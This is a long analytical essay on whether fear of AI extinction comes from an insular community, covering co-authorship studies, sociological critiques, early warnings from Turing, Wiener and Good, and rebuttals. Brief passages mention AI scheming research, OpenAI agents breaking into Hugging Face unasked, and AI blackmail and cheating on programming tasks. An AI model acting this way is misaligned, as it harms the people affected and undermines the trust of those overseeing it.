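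That finding is strong evidence that AI abilities tend to improve together, but weaker evidence that they are a single ability. Large companies have more lawyers, delivery vans and printers than small ones, so a single number for size would largely predict how many of each a company has, even though the three are separate things. Similarly, larger AI models have more computing power and data behind them, which could improve many separate abilities at once. Alexander can accept this, because his forecast requires only that the abilities improve. A more serious problem for him is that the factor comes from comparing models with other models, on tasks that researchers can easily score. It doesn't show where people belong on the scale, or whether the untested abilities are rising too.

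Hanania suggested in an earlier exchange with Pinker, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, that long arguments about *g* may have primed people to imagine all minds on a single scale. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether such a scale exists.

Alexander accepts that AI is currently "spiky", much better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects continued progress to eventually make it better than people even at its weakest skills. Suppose human ability is 100 on two skills, and a system scores 150 on one and 40 on the other. If both scores rise by 10 points a year, the system catches up on the weaker skill in six years, but if that score stops at 80, it never catches up. The dispute therefore depends more on whether any important ability will stop improving than on what intelligence is. *The Problem*, an essay by people who fear superintelligence, gives a reason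 to doubt that AI will stay near the human level for long. The birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

Alexander also recalled a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses Pinker's reasoning to argue that no machine can be bigger than a human. According to the parody, "bigger" means nothing, because snakes are long but not tall and bubbles have a large surface but little substance. A cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person, so the parody shows that a vague word can have clear cases. But a cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, width and weight, while it is disputed whether AI will exceed people in every way that matters.

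Some believers do talk as Pinker says they do. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This number is hard to interpret, because IQ scores only rank people against one another, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Robbins's question, "Smarter at what?", is a good objection to Wang's claim. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's argument, which doesn't depend on multiplying intelligence.

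Pinker replied at far greater length on 23 November, and began by ridiculing the ending of "AI 2027". He pointed out that its writers had named 2027 as their most likely year, which was only about six weeks away. But they meant the year human-level AI would arrive, and in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

Pinker's point about experiments is a better objection to that ending. A brilliant mind can't work out by thought alone how a new virus will behave in billions of different bodies, so a machine planning a silent plague would need tests, which take time and might expose the plan. Alexander's side can answer that a more capable researcher needs fewer experiments, and that a machine could beat people without being omniscient, since people also have to learn from experiments.

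## The argument from insularity

People who fear AI sometimes point out how many able people share the fear. Critics reply that this agreement counts for less than it seems to, because many of these people have read the same books, work for the same few organisations and socialise together. Sensible people who mostly talk to one another can all become more certain than their evidence allows, even if none of them is greedy or thinks like a programmer.

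### How a group becomes surer

Suppose a student thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. She reads a book that she thinks should double those odds to 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent. Then she moves into a house with nine other people who are also convinced. If each of them has separate evidence as strong as the book, she should double her odds nine more times, to 1,024 to 19, or 98 per cent. But if they have all just read the same book, she should stay at about 10 per cent, since she learns little from their agreement except that she probably didn't misread it.

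An average of many estimates is usually more accurate than one estimate because people's errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares don't cancel. In most real groups, errors are partly shared. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of estimates from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent people. Asking another thousand members of the same group would still give the equivalent of about two.

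People can also mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent support. For example, a researcher might tell a friend that she is worried about AI risk, the friend might write a post saying that researchers are worried, and the researcher might then take the post as confirmation.

Recruitment, like selective funding, makes agreement look stronger, because students who find the argument weak tend to stop coming to reading groups. Some who stay may not have examined it closely. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post for people who do this recruiting, describes members who skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others notice their confusion but believe the conclusions anyway. Such people might still do useful work, as the post acknowledges, but nobody should count them as additional informed believers.

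Deferring to people who know more is often reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything. But if a hundred people defer to Yudkowsky, their agreement is not further evidence that he is right. Some people in the field try to guard against this. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), conducted in 2023 and early 2024, the interviewer told participants to answer from their own understanding and not to defer to others, and also asked what big mistakes the community had made.

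People can even defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally disagreed with the claim that advancing AI and aligning it were mutually exclusive goals, but they expected the rest of the community to agree with it. A newcomer who kept quiet about their own disagreement to fit in would have been conforming to a view that most colleagues didn't hold.

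### Shared houses and employers

Sonia Joseph was 14 when she first read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a boy wizard who tests spells with the scientific method. She read it four times in her teens, went on to his other writing and became interested in effective altruism. After finishing a neuroscience degree in 2019, she moved to the Bay Area to work in AI research. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023), the community that had seemed large online was small and close in person. Many members worked together, invested in one another's companies, lived in communal houses and socialised mainly with each other, sometimes in a web of polyamorous relationships. Joseph at first found this freeing and exciting. The article also covers alleged abuse in these circles.

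Living like this makes it harder to change one's mind, though it doesn't make anyone's arguments worse. A person who stopped believing in AI risk might have to explain it to an employer, a landlord and a partner. Someone with doubts therefore has a reason to keep them private, so the others hear less disagreement than there is.

The organisations are closely connected too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* uses the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies that make those models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, and is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main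 funder, so this criticism comes from inside the network as well.

Some of these close ties are ordinary. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the trouble couples have finding jobs at the same university. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that colleagues handled their conflicts of interest in good faith. Close ties also save time. When Alex Altair, an independent researcher, was vetting applicants for a new team, he could trust people he knew but had to investigate every stranger.

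Insularity may lead many people to pursue the same idea at once. A recent example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. University researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods. This is good evidence that fashion affects which research projects people choose, but weaker evidence that it affects belief that AI could cause extinction, since Hendrycks is himself one of the best-known people warning about that.

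### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began the most detailed outside study of the AI risk community at Princeton in spring 2022. They wanted to know how a few small groups' interest in the subject had grown into a well-funded field. Their paper appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and extinction have merged into one epistemic community, a network whose members share values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge.

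They also use the term "epistemic culture", the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term for the practices by which a group produces and spreads knowledge. She compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and found that the two groups establish facts in very different ways. Having an epistemic culture is therefore normal and doesn't count against a group's conclusions.

*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) traces how the founding texts on existential risk connect to longtermism and effective altruism. It then identifies the research, fellowships, institutions and community-building that donors funded, and describes what the money produced. This is a good way to map a field, but a study that follows funding will find a community organised around its funders, and it can't measure how accurate anyone's beliefs are.

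The first of the four sites they describe is the internet. Someone who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wants to discuss it can find LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours then advises young people on careers and directs some of them to jobs in AI alignment, including at OpenAI. A reader can therefore find both friends and a job within the same network.

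At the second site, forecasting, organisations hire forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a test. Ahmed writes that if a model reaches it early, some people in the field conclude that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and that safety research needs more money. This reasoning is sound if a late result would reassure them just as much, but if they treat late results as lucky escapes, forecasting can only make them more worried. In the community's favour, publishing dated forecasts lets outsiders catch the community's mistakes, which a group protecting its beliefs would want to avoid.

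The third site is research, much of which concerns unexpected abilities in larger models, aligning systems with human values, and protection against rare but very destructive events, such as a crash caused by automated trading. The remaining category, "systemic safety", is a miscellaneous one that covers how people use AI in practice. It includes privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias, although researchers in AI ethics hold whole conferences on these subjects.

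The fourth is prize competitions, in which entrants submit code or papers to solve a technical challenge, for prizes that can total up to $1 million. Ahmed and her colleagues saw more and more of these competitions at ordinary computer science conferences, where organisers hoped to bring AI safety into the mainstream. A closed group would be unlikely to seek outsiders in this way, though the sponsors still choose the questions.

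Sam Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University who had taken leave to work at Anthropic, said in a talk that most advocates of AI safety came from communities built around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism. His point became central to the study. Ahmed noticed that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with these ideas but still had to pass through institutions shaped by them. She fears an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. A field that relies on one set of assumptions could make the same mistake everywhere.

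A serious weakness of her account is its claim that the idea of safety behind the British government's AI summit in November 2023 looked to a future hundreds of years away. Longtermists do care about the distant future, but Yudkowsky had been arguing for years that AI could destroy humanity within decades. This matters because a danger a decade away is harder to put off than one centuries away. Critics of AI safety have shared journals and assumptions too, and the journal issue had its own point of view. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes its editors as arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications.

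### Criticism from within

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related criticism in 2021, while working at Oxford and Cambridge, the British universities best known for studying human extinction. In their paper "Democratising Risk", they argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare. They thought a small, unrepresentative group was deciding what counted as a catastrophe for all of humanity, and confusing its moral commitments with its analysis of the dangers. They wanted a wider range of researchers and more say for the public.

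Cremer had described the social side of the problem in a forum post the year before. Effective altruist organisations preferred to hire "value-aligned" people, meaning those who already shared the movement's goals and ways of thinking. She warned that this would produce a homogeneous group that admired intelligence, deferred to its leaders and became too confident.

When they published the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from effective altruist donors. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this was true. But the warning could silence people even if it was false, because a young researcher can't safely test it.

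Their proposal for more democracy would give people who bear a risk a say in whether it is acceptable, and they have a strong claim to one. But a vote can't establish how likely the risk is. If specialists are right that extinction is possible and the public thinks it isn't, consulting the public won't make anyone safer.

The community has changed a lot since 2021. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. People have also held public protests, though Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*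 argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

More people doesn't necessarily mean more independent opinions. MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so its mentors can choose among many applicants, and a small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds it. The arrival of established academics matters more because they already had careers and reputations elsewhere.

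### Who writes papers with whom

If the AI safety community is unusually closed, its members should rarely write papers with outsiders. Roytburg and Miller tested this with AI ethics researchers as the outsiders in a 2026 conference paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 with ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

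They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1, one with only ethics keywords scored 0, and anything in between counted as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They built the author network from the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

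Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. It may seem impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both of the others, but it isn't. Suppose there are 1,000 links:

| Link | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety researcher with safety researcher | 469 |
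| Ethics researcher with ethics researcher | 362 |
| Safety researcher with ethics researcher | 169 |

Of the 1,000 links, 831 (83.1 per cent) are between researchers in the same group. The share is lower for each group taken separately. Of the 638 links that involve safety researchers, 469 (73.5 per cent) are within safety, and of the 531 that involve ethics researchers, 362 (68.2 per cent) are within ethics. These shares are lower because the 169 links between the groups count towards each group's total but only once towards the overall total.

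If researchers with these numbers of links chose co-authors at random, only about 51 per cent of links would stay within a group. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels and rewired the network, and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the division. The two groups were also further apart in the network than they would be by chance. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

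Ethics researchers are almost as likely as safety researchers to write papers within their own group, so these results don't show that safety researchers are unusually insular. Researchers usually write with people who have similar skills, and a comparison of computer vision and robotics might also find little co-authorship between the two fields. If working in closed circles makes people overconfident, the concern applies to ethics researchers as well as safety researchers.

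The results also exclude many people. The example with 1,000 links reproduces all three published percentages exactly but has no category for mixed authors, although 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left those authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side. However, "mixed" is a broad label that would include someone with nine papers on safety who once used a keyword about fairness.

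Roytburg and Miller emphasise how few people connect AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration seems to come from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from a quarrel between the fields.

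The study covers conference papers. Its biggest omission is the preprints, company reports and forums that critics worry about most. A search for safety keywords also finds many people who work on ordinary reliability and may never have thought about extinction. The study is therefore better evidence of how computer scientists collaborate than of how Rationalists in Berkeley form their beliefs.

### Separate groups with overlapping subjects

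Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They compared the words in titles and abstracts, and then one of the researchers labelled every paper by the risks it discussed.

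The ethics papers discussed injustice, racial disparity and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions far more, while the safety papers discussed catastrophic risks, attacks on models and situations missing from the training data more. Papers in both fields raised concerns about systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The most common group of risks in the safety papers was mundane, such as bad modelling choices and poor tests. Much of the safety field's work could continue unchanged even if nobody believed AI might cause human extinction.

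The two sets of papers have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the recent change comes from researchers using AI to help them write, which makes everybody's prose more similar.

The two studies are compatible, since people can work on the same problem without working together. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Both studies leave out forum posts, where Ahmed found the community's discussions.

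Asking researchers gives a better idea of how separation affects their beliefs. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. An interviewee who works on governance said of a conference meant for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". A technical researcher suspected that people in AI safety were somewhat prejudiced against universities because they thought much of the good research had come from elsewhere.

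The survey's respondents also rated four dangers, including human extinction and biased decisions. The disciplines largely agreed about how serious each danger was, and both of these came out as high risks. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the dangers were closer. If separate circles had produced separate beliefs, technical researchers should have rated extinction very differently from social scientists.

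This is some of the most direct evidence against the insularity argument, but its sample is skewed toward sympathetic researchers. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. Researchers who think talk of extinction is a harmful distraction probably stayed away.

### Working outside universities

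The community began to separate from universities partly because universities weren't interested. Saphra compares academics' old suspicion of the community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who wanted to study superintelligence in 2005 could hardly have found a supervisor, let alone a grant. Yudkowsky's institute and its donors gave such people somewhere to work.

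Computing costs, access to models and pay now also draw AI researchers away from universities. Transformer puts the cost of computing for a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. Many researchers think they need to join a company to study the newest models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics do. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research offer more freedom than a company and fewer delays than a university.

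Speed matters most to people who expect the danger soon. Even a quick conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months in this field is like three years anywhere else. If AI may become uncontrollable in two years, spending one of them on revisions looks irresponsible. But this reasoning assumes that the danger is near, which is the belief critics want reviewers to examine. As the community's sense of urgency grows, it allows less time for that review.

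Some reasons are less flattering. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Defenders of the forums can point out that peer review in machine learning is often poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, had two committees judge the same 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of them. Most machine learning researchers, like the AI safety community, now post their papers online before review. On LessWrong, a writer can get detailed and good-natured criticism within a day.

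Forum readers choose what to read, and most of them accept the forum's basic assumptions, whereas an assigned reviewer usually has no reason to want the writer's conclusion to be true. The Alignment Forum makes the problem worse by admitting people only after existing members trust them, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. Krueger has complained that LessWrong long endorsed unsupported claims, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents", and that such claims make experienced academics dismiss the whole community as ignorant and overconfident.

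In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat a mistake made in research on ape language. In the 1970s several teams believed they had taught chimpanzees to use signs as a language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the teams, later studied the videotapes and found that his chimpanzee had mostly been imitating its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues noted that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expected AI to be dangerous had written most of the papers on scheming, and might read too much into odd behaviour. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

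More recent evidence depends less on that group. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and although people can argue about why, establishing that it happened did not depend on interpretation by researchers who had expected a break-in.

Companies also review research internally, which tends to discourage alarm. A former OpenAI employee described lawyers, policy staff and communications staff searching research papers for anything unflattering and commenting mostly on appearances. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI will be had to meet a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. Insularity inside a company can therefore make outsiders less worried than the evidence warrants.

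### Proposed remedies

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share tests, conferences and methods. One of their proposed tests would require a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly. They want panels of researchers from both fields to review papers. They also suggest that ethics researchers use interpretability to audit algorithms, and that safety researchers borrow ways of involving the public in decisions about which values a system should follow.

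Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh aim for less unity. They would start with problems both fields already have, such as bad benchmarks, and leave deeper disagreements about values in the open. They also recommend structured debate, including workshops where each side looks for faults in the other's work. One researcher Bo and colleagues interviewed similarly warned against expecting fields to erase their differences.

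These proposals would probably improve research, but they mostly don't address overconfidence about extinction. A model can pass a joint test of security and fairness without showing whether a superintelligence would be controllable. Two groups can also work well together and still make the same mistake.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, concentrates on checking claims. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and different levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously.

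The pilot doesn't show much about alignment research in particular. Navaie did all the coding alone, and with only ten papers, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent. A new paper also can't usually cite a replication of its own result, because nobody has had time to attempt one. A fairer test would be to wait a few years, count how many important results people outside the original circle had tried to reproduce, and compare that with other branches of machine learning.

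An easier remedy would deal directly with counting the same arguments repeatedly. Before a group discusses the risk, each member could privately write down an estimate, the reasons for it and where those reasons came from. If 50 people give similar figures but 40 of them cite the same two books, the group would know not to count them as 50 separate judgements. It could then spend its time on the books' arguments, preferably with someone who had found them unconvincing.

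## The reply that a belief's origin does not settle its truth

People who defend concern about AI risk reply to their cultural critics that the worry is older than Silicon Valley, that many who hold it live elsewhere, and that some of the Valley's most powerful people oppose it. They also say that even a perfect account of why people believe something can't show that the belief is false.

### Before Silicon Valley

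In May 1951, Alan Turing told BBC listeners that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He supposed that people might keep such machines in their place by turning off the power at the right moments, but would still feel humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk from around then, he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and eventually take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Scholars disagree about how far Turing was joking, and he didn't call for any action. Butler had first written about machines replacing people while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand.

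In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers didn't put in. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who had written them. He was especially worried about speed, because people might understand everything a machine did, but too late to switch it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

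Wiener compared all this to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought nobody could be completely both.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added an argument about self-improvement in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building it early.

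These dates rule out the theory that venture capitalists or effective altruists invented the worry. They are weaker evidence against other cultural explanations. Turing, Wiener and Good were all mathematicians, so their warnings fit the argument from technical training quite well. Turing and Good were also colleagues, so their warnings are hardly independent. Wiener's cybernetics was popular with the Californian commune members whom Fred Turner describes, which makes Wiener one of the Valley's intellectual ancestors.

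Critics can also accept that the idea is old and ask why it caught on when it did. Ben Landau-Taylor suggests an answer in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). Stories about robots replacing people go back at least to the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and he thinks Yudkowsky and his allies added the claim that it will happen soon. Turing had expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. The early warnings are good evidence that thoughtful people outside the present community considered the danger possible, but they don't support any particular date.

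### Toronto and Montreal

Some of the best-known people who now hold the belief also came to it from outside. Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio has spent most of his at the University of Montreal. In 2018 they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Both publicly voiced much more alarm in 2023, after chatbots proved more capable than they had expected. Neither needed the AI safety community for a job or a reputation. TPR places Hinton among what it calls "safetyists", a faction it separates from the effective altruists.

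Neither Hinton nor Bengio is a perfectly independent witness. Hinton worked for Google for a decade, and both could have read Bostrom. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has much the same training and thinks the fear of extinction is badly exaggerated. Still, Hinton and Bengio show that an eminent scientist can reach the belief without belonging to Berkeley's social scene. Surveys are a better guide to how often that happens.

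### Silicon Valley's opposition

Much of Silicon Valley's money and influence goes toward opposing AI regulation or a slowdown in development. According to TPR, Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against people who want regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to most AI developers, has become one of the industry's main opponents of a slowdown. Brockman's part in the fund counts against the view that AI companies spread fear to obtain regulation, though companies, and even colleagues, can want different things.

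Josh Marshall points out in Talking Points Memo that Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. Because the same culture produces so many of both, it may explain why its members take AI so seriously, but it doesn't explain as well what they decide to do about it.

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up whose goal is to automate all work, had been on the edge of this community. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and received money from Open Philanthropy. They expect AI to become extremely capable but don't expect it to kill everyone. They wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) to answer critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. It argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published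 that year by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter making this case contains a dialogue between aliens and a story about an imaginary company, but almost no experimental results. The book's online supplement does list real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices and therefore poor evidence of alien drives. They compare suspecting friendly systems of hiding murderous goals to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to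 poison everybody, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the moral views of the surrounding culture. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in roughly Microsoft's current position, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that time people could find faults and correct them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

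Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted the essay, made some good replies. One argued that certain kinds of deception may not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence today isn't very reassuring. Another pointed out that a superintelligence wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since ordinary human selfishness would be enough. But the complaint about evidence is a strong one, because today's misbehaviour can't support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory if nothing today's systems do could count against it.

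The attack on Hugging Face fits parts of both accounts, since nobody asked for it and people found out in time to respond. The two sides disagree about whether people will still find out in time when the systems are much more capable.

Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science, by which they mean that it is untestable. They say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

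### When a belief's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by its origin. The German chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are poor evidence about molecules, but later chemists confirmed by better methods that benzene is a ring. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", TPR reports. As an answer to a warning about AI, that slogan commits the genetic fallacy because it names a group of believers without addressing what they believe.

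A debunking argument is more careful. The claim is that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came from the pill should stop trusting it until they check a history book. Napoleon did lose, so the belief is true, but the person had no good reason to hold it.

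Such an argument is sound when the proposed causes explain the belief and would have produced it even if it were false, and when the believer has no other good evidence for it. Even then, the right response is to suspend judgement and look at the question again, because the argument does not support the opposite belief.

Culture doesn't usually work like Joyce's pill. Suppose a student joins a reading group on AI risk and comes out worried, partly because of the arguments she heard there. If she can tell good arguments from bad ones, bad arguments would have been less likely to worry her, so her belief depends to some extent on the truth. If she mostly wanted to agree with her new friends, her belief doesn't depend on the truth. A critic therefore has to know how the culture led someone to worry, not just where they lived.

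The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. He realised that he probably accepted it because he had studied at Oxford. Students at Harvard, who had heard much the same arguments, mostly rejected it. This bothered him, and it should bother anyone who shares the opinions common where they live. Still, the distinction is either sound or it isn't, so one of the two universities was leading its students towards the correct view.

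### The visitors in robes

In a 2016 talk on his site Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski offers a reason to distrust an argument even if you can't find anything wrong with it. He imagines that people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour and end up completely convinced. If you take what Cegłowski calls the inside view, you judge their arguments on the merits and join them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult, even though their arguments are good.

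Cegłowski knew that he was easily persuaded. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also borrowed a lesson from Scott Alexander, who had once believed each crackpot history he read until he read the rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that his feeling of conviction was weak evidence. Alexander still worries about AI, so he evidently doesn't think the lesson rules out that worry.

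Much of Cegłowski's outside argument in Idle Words is about how the belief affects people. He said it makes a 20-year-old developer responsible for the happiness of trillions of future beings. He thought it also gives powerful men an excuse to try to take over the world before a machine does. He called it a religion that committed atheists can join, with a godlike being, an urgent deadline, four routes to immortality and a need for money. These could be good reasons to keep believers away from power, but they aren't reasons to think the machines will be harmless, because a true belief could affect people in the same way.

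MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It accepted that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person's ideas, but held that the person's appearance should hardly matter once you have heard their arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis, instead of looking at the engineering, would have lost.

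MIRI also imagined two clowns, one saying that 2 + 2 = 4 and the other that 2 + 2 = 5. Mocking their costumes works equally well against both, but showing that a sum implies 0 = 1 refutes only the clown who is wrong. MIRI distrusts outside arguments because they work just as well against unusual ideas that are true. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, almost any outside argument would have supported ignoring him.

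The clown example works for listeners who can do the sum, but Cegłowski was worried about those who can't. Someone who can't tell a sound argument about superintelligence from an unsound one learns little from hearing it, so the robes may be the best evidence they have. The Wright brothers example also supports the institute's case less than it seems to. Someone who had bet against every inventor with a flying machine would have lost to the Wrights and won nearly all the other bets. That policy works well if every bet is the same size, but it is terrible if one mistake can do more harm than all the others combined. MIRI makes a similar point about dangers that nobody can test easily.

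The institute also offered some outside evidence, in a footnote naming ten AI researchers as a sign that the idea's supporters look respectable enough. It lists six of them, including Hinton, at universities or research institutes, and the other four at companies such as IBM and Microsoft. If an idea is less credible because some supporters wear robes, it is presumably more credible when others hold professorships.

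Cegłowski also made direct objections, some of which have dated. He said that practical AI came from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, so a system could improve itself only by retraining on more data. But AI already helps to make better AI in another way, by writing researchers' code. He also said that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant mind without a body might not be able to make people do what it wants. MIRI answered that an AI system with an internet connection could hire someone. Anyone can test objections like these against what AI systems do, whereas the outside argument is as persuasive now as it was in 2016 only because nothing that happens in AI could affect it.

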